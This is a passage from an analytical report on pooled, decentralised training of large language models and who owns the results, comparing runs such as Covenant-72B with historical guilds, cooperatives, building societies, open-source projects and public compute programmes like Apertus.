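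Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two earlier pooled models and with two of similar size that single organisations had trained in data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers on tests of school science (ARC-Challenge), common sense (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (MMLU):

| Model | Parameters | Trained on | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
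| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Pooled computers | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Pooled computers | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Pooled computers | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | 65 billion | One cluster | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | One cluster | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the models trained on pooled computers and roughly equal to K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. Its lead over those two on MMLU came from the last 1.3% of its training text, which was of higher quality than the rest. Before training on that text, it scored 62.5, below both.

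These comparisons don't show how much pooling itself worsens a model, because the models also differ in training text and methods. Pluralis made a cleaner comparison by training its 8.6-billion-parameter design on the same text in an ordinary cluster, for a little under half the length of the pooled run. The cluster-trained model made slightly smaller prediction errors.

Covenant-72B was also compared with a weak model. It matched LLaMA-2-70B 32 months after Meta released that model in July 2023, whereas the best open-weight models trail closed ones by two to ten months. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, thinks people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026 (newsletter *ImportAI 449*).

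### Other runs, before and since

| Run | Tokens | Operations | Hardware per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Eight H100 chips |
| Consilience | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Eight B200 chips |
| Orion-100B | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | One A100 chip |
| Pluralis-8B | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | One graphics card with 24 GB |

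Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with up to 14 approved participants. Communication took 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training, even though the model was a seventh the size of Covenant-72B. The company went back to a single cluster for the later, larger INTELLECT-3.

Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what a model would get by guessing, since each question has four possible answers. Its developer, Nous Research, ended the run early. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research said that the run had proved the method and that the organisation would now concentrate on performance. One of its next projects was to fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

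Orion-100B has more parameters than any other model in the table, but it was built to test the system, not to be useful. The company Macrocosmos split it into 16 stages, ran three copies on 48 chips in five American data centres, and stopped after about two days to save money. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a speed of about 9,000 tokens a second, or 65% of the speed the same chips would reach side by side. At that rate, training on as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on would take nearly four years. Macrocosmos hasn't yet opened the system to untrusted participants, so the test shows that distant chips can train a large model together, but it doesn't show that many independent owners can do so.

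Pluralis-8B is better evidence on that point. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, outsiders contributed 330 machines, which joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times. Training continued steadily and processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an ordinary cluster of H100s. Pluralis had more volunteers than places. It admitted only about 60 outside machines at once, and 404 of the 612 would-be contributors never got in.

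No larger pooled run seems to have finished since then. In April 2026, after a dispute between Bittensor and Covenant AI, the network's supporters were planning a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the plan as a bet that the network's reward system matters more than the people who built it.

A single donor is meanwhile providing more computing power than all these pools. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an openly developed model that runs on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens. That takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Anyone can follow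 the experiments and read the code, but the project needed one rich owner's permission to use the chips.

### Can pooled runs catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. But the computation used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch calculated that pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. It concluded that they won't catch up before the end of 2030.

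The growth rates alone barely support that conclusion. A thousandfold gap that shrinks fourfold a year closes in five years, at the very end of 2030. Epoch's better argument is that pooled projects will run out of computers to recruit.

It compares them with two networks that did recruit on a huge scale. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 40 times as many as Covenant-72B took. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a one-gigawatt data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, so this comparison only shows how much people will invest in a shared network that pays them. Folding@home may also overstate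 what a training network could achieve, because its computers work on separate simulations and hardly need to communicate.

From these cases, Epoch estimates that pooled runs could grow by a further 50 to 5,000 times, leaving room for three to six more years of rapid growth. But at 20-fold a year, the runs would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch's three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, which is how fast the gap closes, not how fast the runs grow. Correcting the estimate strengthens Epoch's conclusion.

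Epoch also seems to have overestimated the speed of the largest network, run by Covenant AI's participants. It estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 1/300 of a frontier data centre's speed. At that rate, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but the run began in September 2025 and Covenant AI announced the result in March 2026. The paper's figures for tokens and time per round imply about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 1/5,000 of the data centre's speed.

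Pooled runs have fallen behind that trend in the year since. If they had grown 20-fold, the largest would now use about 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B is still the largest, and Pluralis-8B used a sixteenth as much computing. If frontier runs grew fivefold again in 2026, the gap is now about 5,000-fold. To close it by the end of 2030, pooled runs would have to grow 42-fold every year if the frontier keeps growing at that rate, or 17-fold if it slows to doubling each year.

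Efficiency also falls as more people join. In tests of DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the amount of computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, the loss is equivalent to cutting computing by a factor of 2.25 with 64 participants and a factor of six with 10,000. Nobody has tested the method on that scale, so the real loss could be larger or smaller. Cruz thinks that adding complete copies of a model brings little benefit beyond a couple of dozen participants, though he is promoting a rival method.

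Better software could recover some of these losses, since few projects combine all the available methods. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey published in October, notes that most systems address only one problem. Orion, for example, split its model but didn't compress the updates sent between copies, because its developers hadn't studied how the two methods interact.

However, software cannot supply the missing chips. In late 2025 the largest data centre held less than 2% of the world's AI compute, so in principle there was plenty elsewhere. But five companies own most of it, and they have little reason to lend chips to a competitor.

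Techniques for training across distant computers may help the largest owners as much as small ones. Microsoft and Google are linking gigawatt-scale data centres so that one training run can draw power in several places, which helps them get round local electricity shortages. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which describes work done at Google DeepMind and Google Research, has the same lead author as the original DiLoCo paper.

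### Who can afford to take part

Covenant-72B was open to everyone, but few people could afford to join. Renting eight B200 chips cost about $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month, at October 2026 prices. Contributors earned rewards, but they had to pay for the chips first. Cruz complains that "almost no one can join" on these terms.

An Orion participant would need only one A100 chip, at about $1.25 an hour. Sixteen A100s, enough to hold one copy of the model, cost $20 an hour, while a Covenant participant's server of eight B200s costs about $50. But the eight B200s are rated about 3.6 times as fast as the 16 A100s, so small participants pay more for each operation in return for a lower price of entry.

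People who already own a suitable machine have the lowest costs. Pluralis Research argues that the owner of an idle gaming card pays only for the electricity to run it. A desktop computer that draws 500 watts uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour at average American household prices.

Many of Pluralis-8B's contributors probably used professional workstations or rented servers rather than typical gaming computers. They needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, another 80 gigabytes of system memory, and a fast connection. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a home computer, and more than a fifth of the machines used a graphics card designed for data centres.

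### Who owns the result

Contributors to a pooled run still own their chips, but they don't necessarily control the run. Pluralis chose the model and the training text for Pluralis-8B, and it used an admission server to control who could join and could refuse to renew a machine's credentials. It also ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which made up 30% of the pooled computing power, and kept some machines in every other stage.

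Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. This gives the public secure access. The contributors who paid for the chips have no special right to the model, and users don't have to pay them, so they depend on Bittensor's rewards. A frontier model would cost them far more, and they would have trouble recovering the money without income from the model.

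*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for contributors to charge for the model they trained. Each of many machines holds only part of the model, so no participant ever has all the weights. Customers can use the model only through the network, and the contributors share the fees.

A participant might try to collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining at different stages. The network prevents this by regularly changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one machine multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. If the network doubles the 6 to 12 and halves the 5 to 2.5, the answer is still 30 times the input. But a participant who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would get only 15 times the input. The real system does this with large random matrices.

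Long and colleagues found that 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the answers of two small models. Repairing a set of mismatched pieces took at least 60% as many tokens as training a new model. The protection depends on nobody controlling a large part of the network. Pluralis-8B did not meet that condition because Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved regular checkpoints, so it could assemble the complete model even if its contributors couldn't.

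If the method works at full scale, it would give contributors a claim on income much like that of a cooperative's members, in proportion to the computing they supply. But users couldn't keep a copy of the model. They would still rent access, from a network of owners instead of a single company, and the model would be lost if everyone holding any one of its stages left.

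## What guilds and cooperatives did in the past

People who train a model on pooled computers pay for chips, while others may be able to use the result for free. Associations of craftsmen, farmers and savers dealt with similar problems long before computers existed, with mixed success. The economist Mancur Olson, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann help explain why.

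### When voluntary associations last

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, even when all of them would gain. Suppose each of an association's 1,000 members can contribute $10, and each contribution creates $30 of benefit that all the members share equally. If everyone contributes, each member receives $30 and is $20 better off. But a member's own contribution returns only $0.03 to that member. Whatever the others do, each member is $9.97 better off not contributing, so if all of them are self-interested, nobody contributes and no benefit is created.

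In a group of two, a contributor gets back 15 for every 10 paid in, so will pay without any agreement. In a group of four the return is only 7.5, but members will notice if one of them stops paying, and may stop too. Olson thought theory couldn't predict what a group of this middling size would do. In a large group nobody notices a missing contribution, and the cost of organising everyone rises.

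A large group can still provide a shared benefit if one member has a large enough stake in it. If one of the 1,000 members receives half of all the benefit, that member gets back 15 for every 10 contributed, and so will contribute even when the other 999 contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Otherwise, Olson saw two remedies. The association can compel people to pay, or it can offer a benefit that only contributors get, such as insurance worth more than the subscription. A critic suggested a third, in which members pledge to pay only if nearly everyone else does. Olson replied that a member whose pledge isn't needed has no reason to make it, and that if every pledge is needed, any member can hold out for a bribe.

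His argument is about benefits that people get even if they don't pay. A club that can lock non-members out of its workshop is less vulnerable to free riders than a club that lobbies for lower taxes, because non-members would get the tax cut too.

Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and much of her work showed that people contribute more than it predicts. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that participants in experiments overuse a shared resource less if they can simply talk to each other. Her studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

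Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* proposed eight design principles that she found consistently in lasting commons, according to Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom's revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014). A table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, lists them. The first four are clear boundaries around the resource and its users, a fair match between what people take and what they contribute, a say in the rules for most of those affected, and monitors who answer to the users. The other four are penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences, cheap ways to settle disputes, official recognition of the group's right to make rules, and, for large systems, small groups nested inside bigger ones.

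The Turkish fishers who admit only local people and patrol their own lagoon follow several of Ostrom's principles. But the lagoon existed before their cooperative did. The principles explain how people look after a resource they already share, and are much less useful for working out how to raise the money to build one.

### Why investors own most companies

Capital is central to the work of Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, who asks why investors own most large companies while farmers own many crop-marketing firms and lawyers own law firms. A firm deals with several groups, including lenders, workers and customers, and any of them could own it. Hansmann expects ownership to go to the group *j* with the lowest total cost:

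*T*ⱼ = *O*ⱼ + Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ

*O*ⱼ is the cost of ownership by that group, such as supervising managers and reaching decisions. *C*ᵢⱼ is the cost of dealing with each group *i* by contract when group *j* owns the firm. An invented electricity company with a local monopoly might have these costs:

| | Investors own it | Customers own it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ownership | 2 | 4 |
| Dealing with customers | 10 | 0 |
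| Dealing with investors | 0 | 5 |
| Dealing with workers | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

Customers should own this company, because they would otherwise have to pay monopoly prices or pay for a regulator. But suppose the company needs far more capital. Outside lenders worry that the owners will gamble with their money, so they charge more or refuse to lend, and the cost of dealing with investors rises from 5 to 15. The total cost under customer ownership is then 21, so investors should own the company.

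Shared ownership is much easier when the owners have similar interests. Farmers' cooperatives usually sell a single crop, even though handling several would spread the risk. Some leading law firms used to divide profits strictly by age, which gave partners no financial reason to work harder but left them little to argue about. In *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, Hansmann (1998) concluded that employee ownership works well in many industries, provided the employees in control have very similar interests.

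Law firms also need little capital, so the partners can supply it themselves. Investment banks used to be partnerships, but many switched to outside shareholders as their capital needs grew. Hansmann is cautious about attributing the switch to capital needs, because customers also became better at judging the banks' work and stock exchanges lifted restrictions on who could own the banks.

American grain farms need a lot of capital and face volatile prices, yet families still own most of them. Hansmann argues that this is because farm work is seasonal, which makes it hard to divide among specialists and leaves large farms with little advantage. High capital costs therefore hurt small owners most when size also brings big savings, as it does in AI.

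### Craft guilds

European craft guilds flourished from about 1100 to 1500, and in some countries they survived past 1800. In most towns, nobody could legally practise a craft without a licence from its guild. The members were masters, who ran their own workshops and employed apprentices and journeymen (trained workers who had not become masters).

*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes guilds as privileged cartels. Rulers granted a guild the exclusive right to make certain goods in a certain area, and the guild gave them part of its profits through taxes, loans and gifts. A weavers' guild could bar non-members from using looms, bleaching fields and cloth-finishing mills. In 1669 a court fined a German weaver the equivalent of a maidservant's annual wage for letting a female servant weave.

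Guilds were expensive to join, and nearly all of them excluded women and Jews. Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, which draws on 17,384 observations from 23 European societies, puts the average entry fee at more than a year's income. In the sixteenth century, the Parisian grocers' guild charged a journeyman about nine years' wages.

Guilds spread ownership among their members. Many allowed each master only one workshop and limited each master's workforce and output. But guild masters made up only 12% to 13% of the inhabitants of sixteenth-century London and Augsburg, and at most 5% in Paris, Florence and Turin. Ogilvie concludes that guilds probably reduced inequality among masters and almost certainly increased it in society as a whole. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to practise trades that guilds had controlled, so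 open competition spread ownership more widely than the guilds had, at least at first.

*Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein 1998) argues that guilds were useful because they made it worthwhile for masters to train apprentices. A master spent time and materials on a new apprentice and recovered the cost later, when the apprentice was skilled but still worked for low pay. A rival who had paid for no training could lure the apprentice away with higher pay. Guilds discouraged this by punishing apprentices who left early and masters who poached them. They also made masters keep their side of the bargain and found new places for apprentices whose masters died.

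Skills then spread in ways the guilds had not entirely intended. Masters worked close together, journeymen carried techniques from town to town, and rulers tempted skilled craftsmen abroad. A glassmaker from Murano, near Venice, came to England in the 1630s for five to ten times his Venetian earnings. Epstein cites an estimate that output per worker in guild-controlled woollen cloth production rose by about 240% between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth. That shows guilds didn't prevent progress, but the growth was only about 0.3% a year, and workers without guilds might have done as well or better.

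Some of the evidence on training also contradicts Epstein. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, found little evidence that guilds successfully enforced apprenticeship. Ogilvie reports that the ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen admitted fewer than a tenth of its masters after a guild apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who had never served one, and the rest bought admission.

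The evidence on entry is more favorable to the guilds. *Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) collected records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21. Most came from outside the town or had no father in the guild. There were extreme exceptions, such as the butchers of 's-Hertogenbosch, who admitted relatives as toddlers. These figures show that most guilds were not restricted to members' families, but they don't measure how many people the fees kept out, and they provide little information about women.

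Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy*, accused Ogilvie of treating one German textile district as typical of Europe. Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that an institution can last for centuries without being efficient. Ogilvie has the better case on who gained from guilds, because places where guilds weakened, such as England and the Low Countries, also had some of Europe's most successful industries. But Epstein has a good answer for England. Its guilds kept training people after losing much of their political power, and he thinks this combination may have given the country its technological lead.

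Ogilvie and Epstein agree that guilds relied on compulsion. Ogilvie argues that it protected a monopoly, while Epstein argues that it stopped people from benefiting from training they hadn't paid for. Compulsion often failed in practice. In 1736, for example, only 32% of Vienna's master artisans belonged to a guild. London is a rough test of what people did when they had a choice. By the late seventeenth century, its guilds could no longer stop citizens from practising any trade they liked, and only 38% of a sample of 850 merchants joined one. The old guilds are therefore poor evidence that a voluntary guild can keep ownership dispersed.

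Guilds are also poor evidence about expensive equipment. Most masters could afford their own tools, and Epstein expects that craftsmen preferred inventions that saved capital and made skill more valuable. In seventeenth-century London, wholesalers and richer weavers brought in ribbon looms up to eight times as productive as the old ones, while small masters and journeymen fought the new looms. Guilds slowed the concentration of ownership with the state's help, partly by resisting costly machines instead of buying them together.

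### Guild socialism and the building guilds

In *Self-Government in Industry* (1917), the English political theorist G. D. H. Cole proposed that the public should own the means of production and that a national guild should run each industry. Every worker in the industry, from labourers to managers, would belong to its guild, whereas medieval craft guilds had admitted only masters as full members. Cole feared that state ownership alone would replace private employers with officials.

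Building workers tried part of the idea. In early 1920, trade unionists in Manchester and London set up guilds to build council houses, and the guilds combined into a National Building Guild the following year. They paid their workers through bad weather and illness, which ordinary building firms did not.

The guilds had skilled workers but almost no capital, so they relied on public money. The Housing Act of 1919 subsidised council housing, and the Ministry of Health approved unusually generous contracts. Councils paid the guilds for labour and materials as the work went on, plus £40 a house towards continuous pay and 6% for equipment and overheads. The guilds needed little money of their own as long as councils paid promptly.

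In 1921 the government cut the housing programme and stopped approving such contracts. The National Building Guild had to bid at fixed or maximum prices and wait longer for its money, just as work became scarce. It borrowed from a bank, expanded too quickly and kept poor accounts. A receiver took over at the end of 1922, and the guild soon disappeared.

The guild depended on one customer for its orders and its working capital. Inspectors had generally praised its houses, so poor workmanship doesn't explain the guild's failure. The guild never owned much equipment, and private builders kept nearly all of the industry.

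### Rural electric cooperatives

American farmers had more lasting help. In 1935 only about one farm in ten had mains electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration that year to lend money for new lines. He expected utilities to build many of them, but farmers' cooperatives were the most eager borrowers. By 1939, 417 cooperatives served 288,000 households, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity.

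From 1944 the cooperatives could borrow at 2% over 35 years. If a mile of line cost $1,000 and served three farms, each farm's share of the repayments would have been about $13 a year, compared with about $20 at 5% interest. Federal engineers also supplied standard designs that made the lines cheaper to build.

The cooperatives avoided Olson's problem because they could disconnect anyone who didn't pay. They also fit Hansmann's theory well. Farmers in one district wanted much the same thing from a power company, and by owning the local monopoly they avoided both high prices and the cost of regulating an outside owner.

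Members own the electric lines through their cooperative, and many cooperatives also jointly own power plants. The cooperatives grew mostly where private companies had declined to provide service. Federal loans helped millions of people become part owners of an expensive network, but the loans did not break up the companies that dominated the cities. Investor-owned utilities still serve most American customers.

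### Mondragon and the failure of Fagor

Members built Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, with less direct help from the state. José María Arizmendiarrieta, a Catholic priest, founded a technical school in the town of Mondragón, and five of its former students started a factory there in 1956. In 1959, the cooperatives set up a bank that lent local people's savings to new cooperatives. Mondragon now has about 80 cooperatives and 70,000 workers, who make products including machine tools and lifts and run a supermarket chain.

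New members pay an entry contribution of roughly €15,000, often in instalments. Each member has one vote and a personal account, to which the cooperative credits part of its profits. Members can normally withdraw this money only when they leave, so the cooperative can invest it in the meantime. The cooperatives also pool some of their profits to help any that are in trouble. Spain's tariffs protected the early factories from foreign competition, and cooperatives still pay lower taxes.

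That safety net had limits. The original factory grew into Fagor Electrodomésticos, one of Europe's larger makers of household appliances. It borrowed heavily and bought the French company Brandt in 2005, then lost much of its market when Spain's housing boom collapsed. The other cooperatives put in large sums, but in October 2013 they refused to lend another €170 million. Fagor went bankrupt with about 5,600 workers, fewer than half of them members.

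Mondragon found jobs in other cooperatives or early retirement for most of the nearly 1,900 Basque members, but employees of the foreign subsidiaries had no such protection. The members still lost the capital in their accounts. Worker-owners risk both their jobs and their savings on the same company, so cooperatives are poorly placed to make large, uncertain investments.

As Hansmann would predict, differences between the cooperatives have also strained the group. In December 2022, the members of Ulma and Orona, two of its most successful industrial cooperatives, voted to leave. Mondragon has spread ownership of factories among tens of thousands of people in one region. It competes with large investor-owned companies elsewhere and increasingly resembles them, with foreign subsidiaries where most workers have no vote.

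### Building societies that voted to become banks

A cooperative can also close because it has done what its members set it up to do. The first known British building society met in a Birmingham inn in 1775. Its members paid into a common fund until there was enough to build or buy each of them a house, and societies of this kind then closed. Later societies were permanent, taking savings from some members and making mortgage loans to others. The members owned the society together and usually had one vote each.

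Over decades, the societies built up large reserves that no individual member could withdraw. The Building Societies Act of 1986 let members vote to turn a society into a company and share its value. Suppose a society has reserves of £1 billion and a million members. Past members built up most of that money, but if the present members vote to convert, they get £1,000 each. They have little reason to preserve the society for future members, and people who open an account shortly before the vote have even less.

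Abbey National converted from a building society to a bank in 1989. The Halifax, the largest society, followed in 1997 after 97% of voting members approved. More than seven million people received Halifax shares, worth over £2,000 per person on average. By 2000, ten societies with about two-thirds of the sector's assets had converted or sold themselves to banks. None of them is still an independent bank. Larger banks bought several, and the government had to nationalise Northern Rock and most of Bradford & Bingley in 2008.

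Nationwide remained a mutual society after its members narrowly rejected conversion in 1998. It had begun requiring new members to give any windfall from a conversion to charity, which removed their main reason to vote for one. In 2024 Nationwide bought the bank Virgin Money, which had taken over the healthier part of Northern Rock. Nationwide's members had no vote on the purchase, so mutual ownership doesn't always give members much control.

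The costly asset in this case was money, which the societies' members owned together for two centuries under favourable laws and with little direct subsidy. The societies competed so well with the big banks that their members could sell them at a profit. Conversion spread share ownership widely for a few years, but large banks eventually took over most of the business.

### Debian and Linux

Free software is harder to sell off. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, released the Linux kernel, the core program that lets other software use a computer's hardware. Its licence allows anyone to use and change the code, but people who distribute a changed version must share their changes on the same terms. Contributors keep the copyright in what they wrote, so a company would need permission from thousands of people to make the whole kernel private.

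Debian, a project Ian Murdock started in 1993, is probably the closest modern equivalent of a voluntary guild. It combines Linux with thousands of other programs into a complete operating system. Its members, who number about 1,000, admit newcomers after checking their identity, skills and commitment to the project's principles. Under a constitution adopted in 1998, members elect a leader every year and can overrule the leader by vote. Debian has no monopoly, because anyone may use or copy the system without joining, and dissatisfied members can start a rival version, as the founders of several other systems have done.

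Members need only an ordinary computer, and companies and universities donate most of the servers. Governments have helped mainly by enforcing copyright, which makes the licences binding.

The Linux kernel has no such democracy. Torvalds has the final say, and trusted maintainers look after different parts. According to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report on kernel development, paid developers did more than 85% of the work. Intel's employees contributed 13%, and people known to be unpaid contributed about 8%. The small program llama.cpp has followed the same pattern.

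Olson's theory helps explain this. Intel sells more processors if Linux runs well on them, so it gains enough to pay for improvements that its competitors can use for free. Volunteers started the kernel, and firms with large stakes now maintain it, which makes it more secure but gives them influence over what developers work on.

Linux kept any one company from owning the operating system that runs most of the world's servers and all of its 500 fastest supercomputers, but it did nothing to disperse ownership of the machines. Amazon and Google run Linux in their data centres without paying for a licence. They can also keep their changes private, because renting out a server doesn't count as distributing the software.

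### Paying for expensive equipment

A cooperative that owns AI chips could refuse to serve people who don't pay, just as a rural cooperative can disconnect a farm. Free riding is a greater threat to a group that trains a model and publishes it. That group would have to rely on donations, public money or a few members with so much to gain that they would pay anyway.

A small number of companies could more easily share a data centre. Hansmann describes how Bank of America created the Visa credit card and licensed it to other banks. Those banks became reluctant to depend on a competitor, and Bank of America eventually sold Visa to the hundreds of banks that used it. Companies that rent chips from their rivals have a similar reason to own some jointly. This would spread ownership among more firms, though not among the public.

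Low-interest public loans would help a chip cooperative much less than they helped farmers. On a 35-year loan, cutting the interest rate from 5% to 2% lowers the yearly payment by about a third. Chips may need replacing after five years, so the borrower would have to repay the loan in about that time. Over five years, the same cut lowers the yearly payment per $1,000 borrowed by only 8%, from $231 to $212. To help much with chips, a government would have to bear part of their cost or risk. Loans like the farmers' are better suited to buildings, power lines and solar panels, which last for decades.

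Members' contributions would not raise much either. If all of Mondragon's 70,000 workers paid €15,000 each, they would raise about €1 billion, a few per cent of the $30 billion or so that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs. Ten million people could pay for one by contributing $3,000 each, and the Halifax shows that a mutual society can have millions of members. But with so many members, most would have little influence, their needs would differ, and they might accept a good offer from a larger company. Nationwide's charity rule offers some protection, and a cooperative could adopt it most easily at the start, before its members have much to gain from a sale.

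## Cooperative and shared AI projects so far

Most shared AI projects avoid the cost of a data centre by using computers that a government, company or donor already owns. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts such projects by what they share and how they govern it.

His taxonomy has five layers: data, compute, models, knowledge (such as benchmarks and software tools) and energy. He crosses them with the eight functions in Ostrom's design principles and rates how far each of the 40 combinations has developed. He rates data highest, because trusts and cooperatives already have established legal forms. Compute has the widest gap between promise and reality. A chip's owner can easily meter its use and turn people away, so private ownership is the default and a shared pool takes deliberate effort.

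The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgement, and he calls them "a map, not a measurement". He also argues that projects sharing only one layer are fragile. For example, if a group pools its computers but one member keeps the trained weights, the group has shared the work but not control of the model. That reasoning is sound, but few projects are old enough to test his further claim that those spanning several layers last longer. One of his main examples, BLOOM, came from a workshop planned to last a year.

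### BLOOM and Apertus

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that works in 46 languages. The BigScience collaboration released it in July 2022, after more than 1,000 researchers had contributed, according to Chatham House. Hugging Face organised the project, and French research agencies provided an estimated €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Volunteers formed working groups that chose the training text and the model's design.

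Training BLOOM on about 366 billion tokens took roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about four-fifths as many as training Covenant-72B took four years later. Anyone can download BLOOM, but its licence forbids certain harmful uses, so it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The state still owned the computer used for training, and BigScience had no permanent income to pay for training a successor.

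Switzerland has made a longer commitment with Apertus, a family of models developed by two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The three institutions publish the weights, code and training data. CSCS (2026) describes the long-term goal as a sovereign alternative to commercial models.

The blog Tutorial of Life (2026) reports that the programme behind Apertus began with a grant of 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity puts the cost of Apertus at 10 million francs, perhaps because he counted only the model. Alps has over 10,000 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, so 10 million chip-hours would take the whole machine about six weeks.

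That was enough to outdo every pooled training run. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was first trained on 15 trillion tokens. This took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 13 times as many as Covenant-72B. In July 2026 the developers released version 1.5, after training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). But at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 170 times as much compute as Alps contains.

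Apertus passed four million downloads within a year, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Its community lead knows of at least 70 organisations or projects that have used it and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents, and Singapore's national AI programme based one of its models for South-East Asian languages on Apertus. Most users seem to want the small version. The Swiss AI page on Hugging Face showed about 699,000 downloads of the 8-billion-parameter version 1.5 and about 8,000 of the 70-billion-parameter one.

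Apertus's main weakness is quality. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found version 1.5 better but hasn't yet used Apertus for client work. The developers limit themselves to public data they can use lawfully, which probably reduces the model's performance somewhat.

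The public institutions decide what to train, and users have no vote. The Apertus licence lets a company sell a modified version without publishing its changes. The "copyleft" licences that protect free software such as Linux do not, so Davis (2026), in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, is too generous in comparing the two. Apertus gives people secure access and unusual freedom to rebuild the model, while Swiss taxpayers pay for it and the state keeps the computer.

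### Public compute programmes

Governments also lend computers to people who want to train their own models. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource gives researchers time on machines and cloud services contributed by federal agencies and companies. A federal task force proposed in 2023 giving it $2.6 billion over six years, but it started the next year as a much smaller pilot. Anthropic spent more than three times the proposed sum on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

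The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC. Since a change to its rules in 2024, it has also set up "AI Factories", which offer European users computing time for AI. One of its machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of roughly H100 speed, or about 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Garrido-Merchán calls the American programme a quasi-commons because officials, not users, choose who gets time on these machines. Its users have only temporary control, like companies that rent chips. They don't pay rent, but they must apply again when their allocation runs out.

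### Data and compute cooperatives

A data cooperative pools its members' personal data and decides who may use it. Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito describe several cooperative projects in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, including MIDATA, a Swiss health-data platform whose members decide whether medical researchers may use their records. They give no membership figures for MIDATA.

Health records give a cooperative more bargaining power than most data would. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Furendal (2024) points out that one person's data is practically worthless until somebody combines it with many other people's. AI companies can also copy much of what people post online without asking. A cooperative can demand a price for its data, or a say in how a developer uses it, only if the developer can't easily get similar data elsewhere. The cooperative still needs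 someone else's chips to train a model.

Hospitals that can't pool their records can use federated learning, which works much like DiLoCo. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and shares only the changes to the model. A consortium of hospitals can own the resulting model jointly. However, if one of them sends corrupted changes, the others can do little except expel it.

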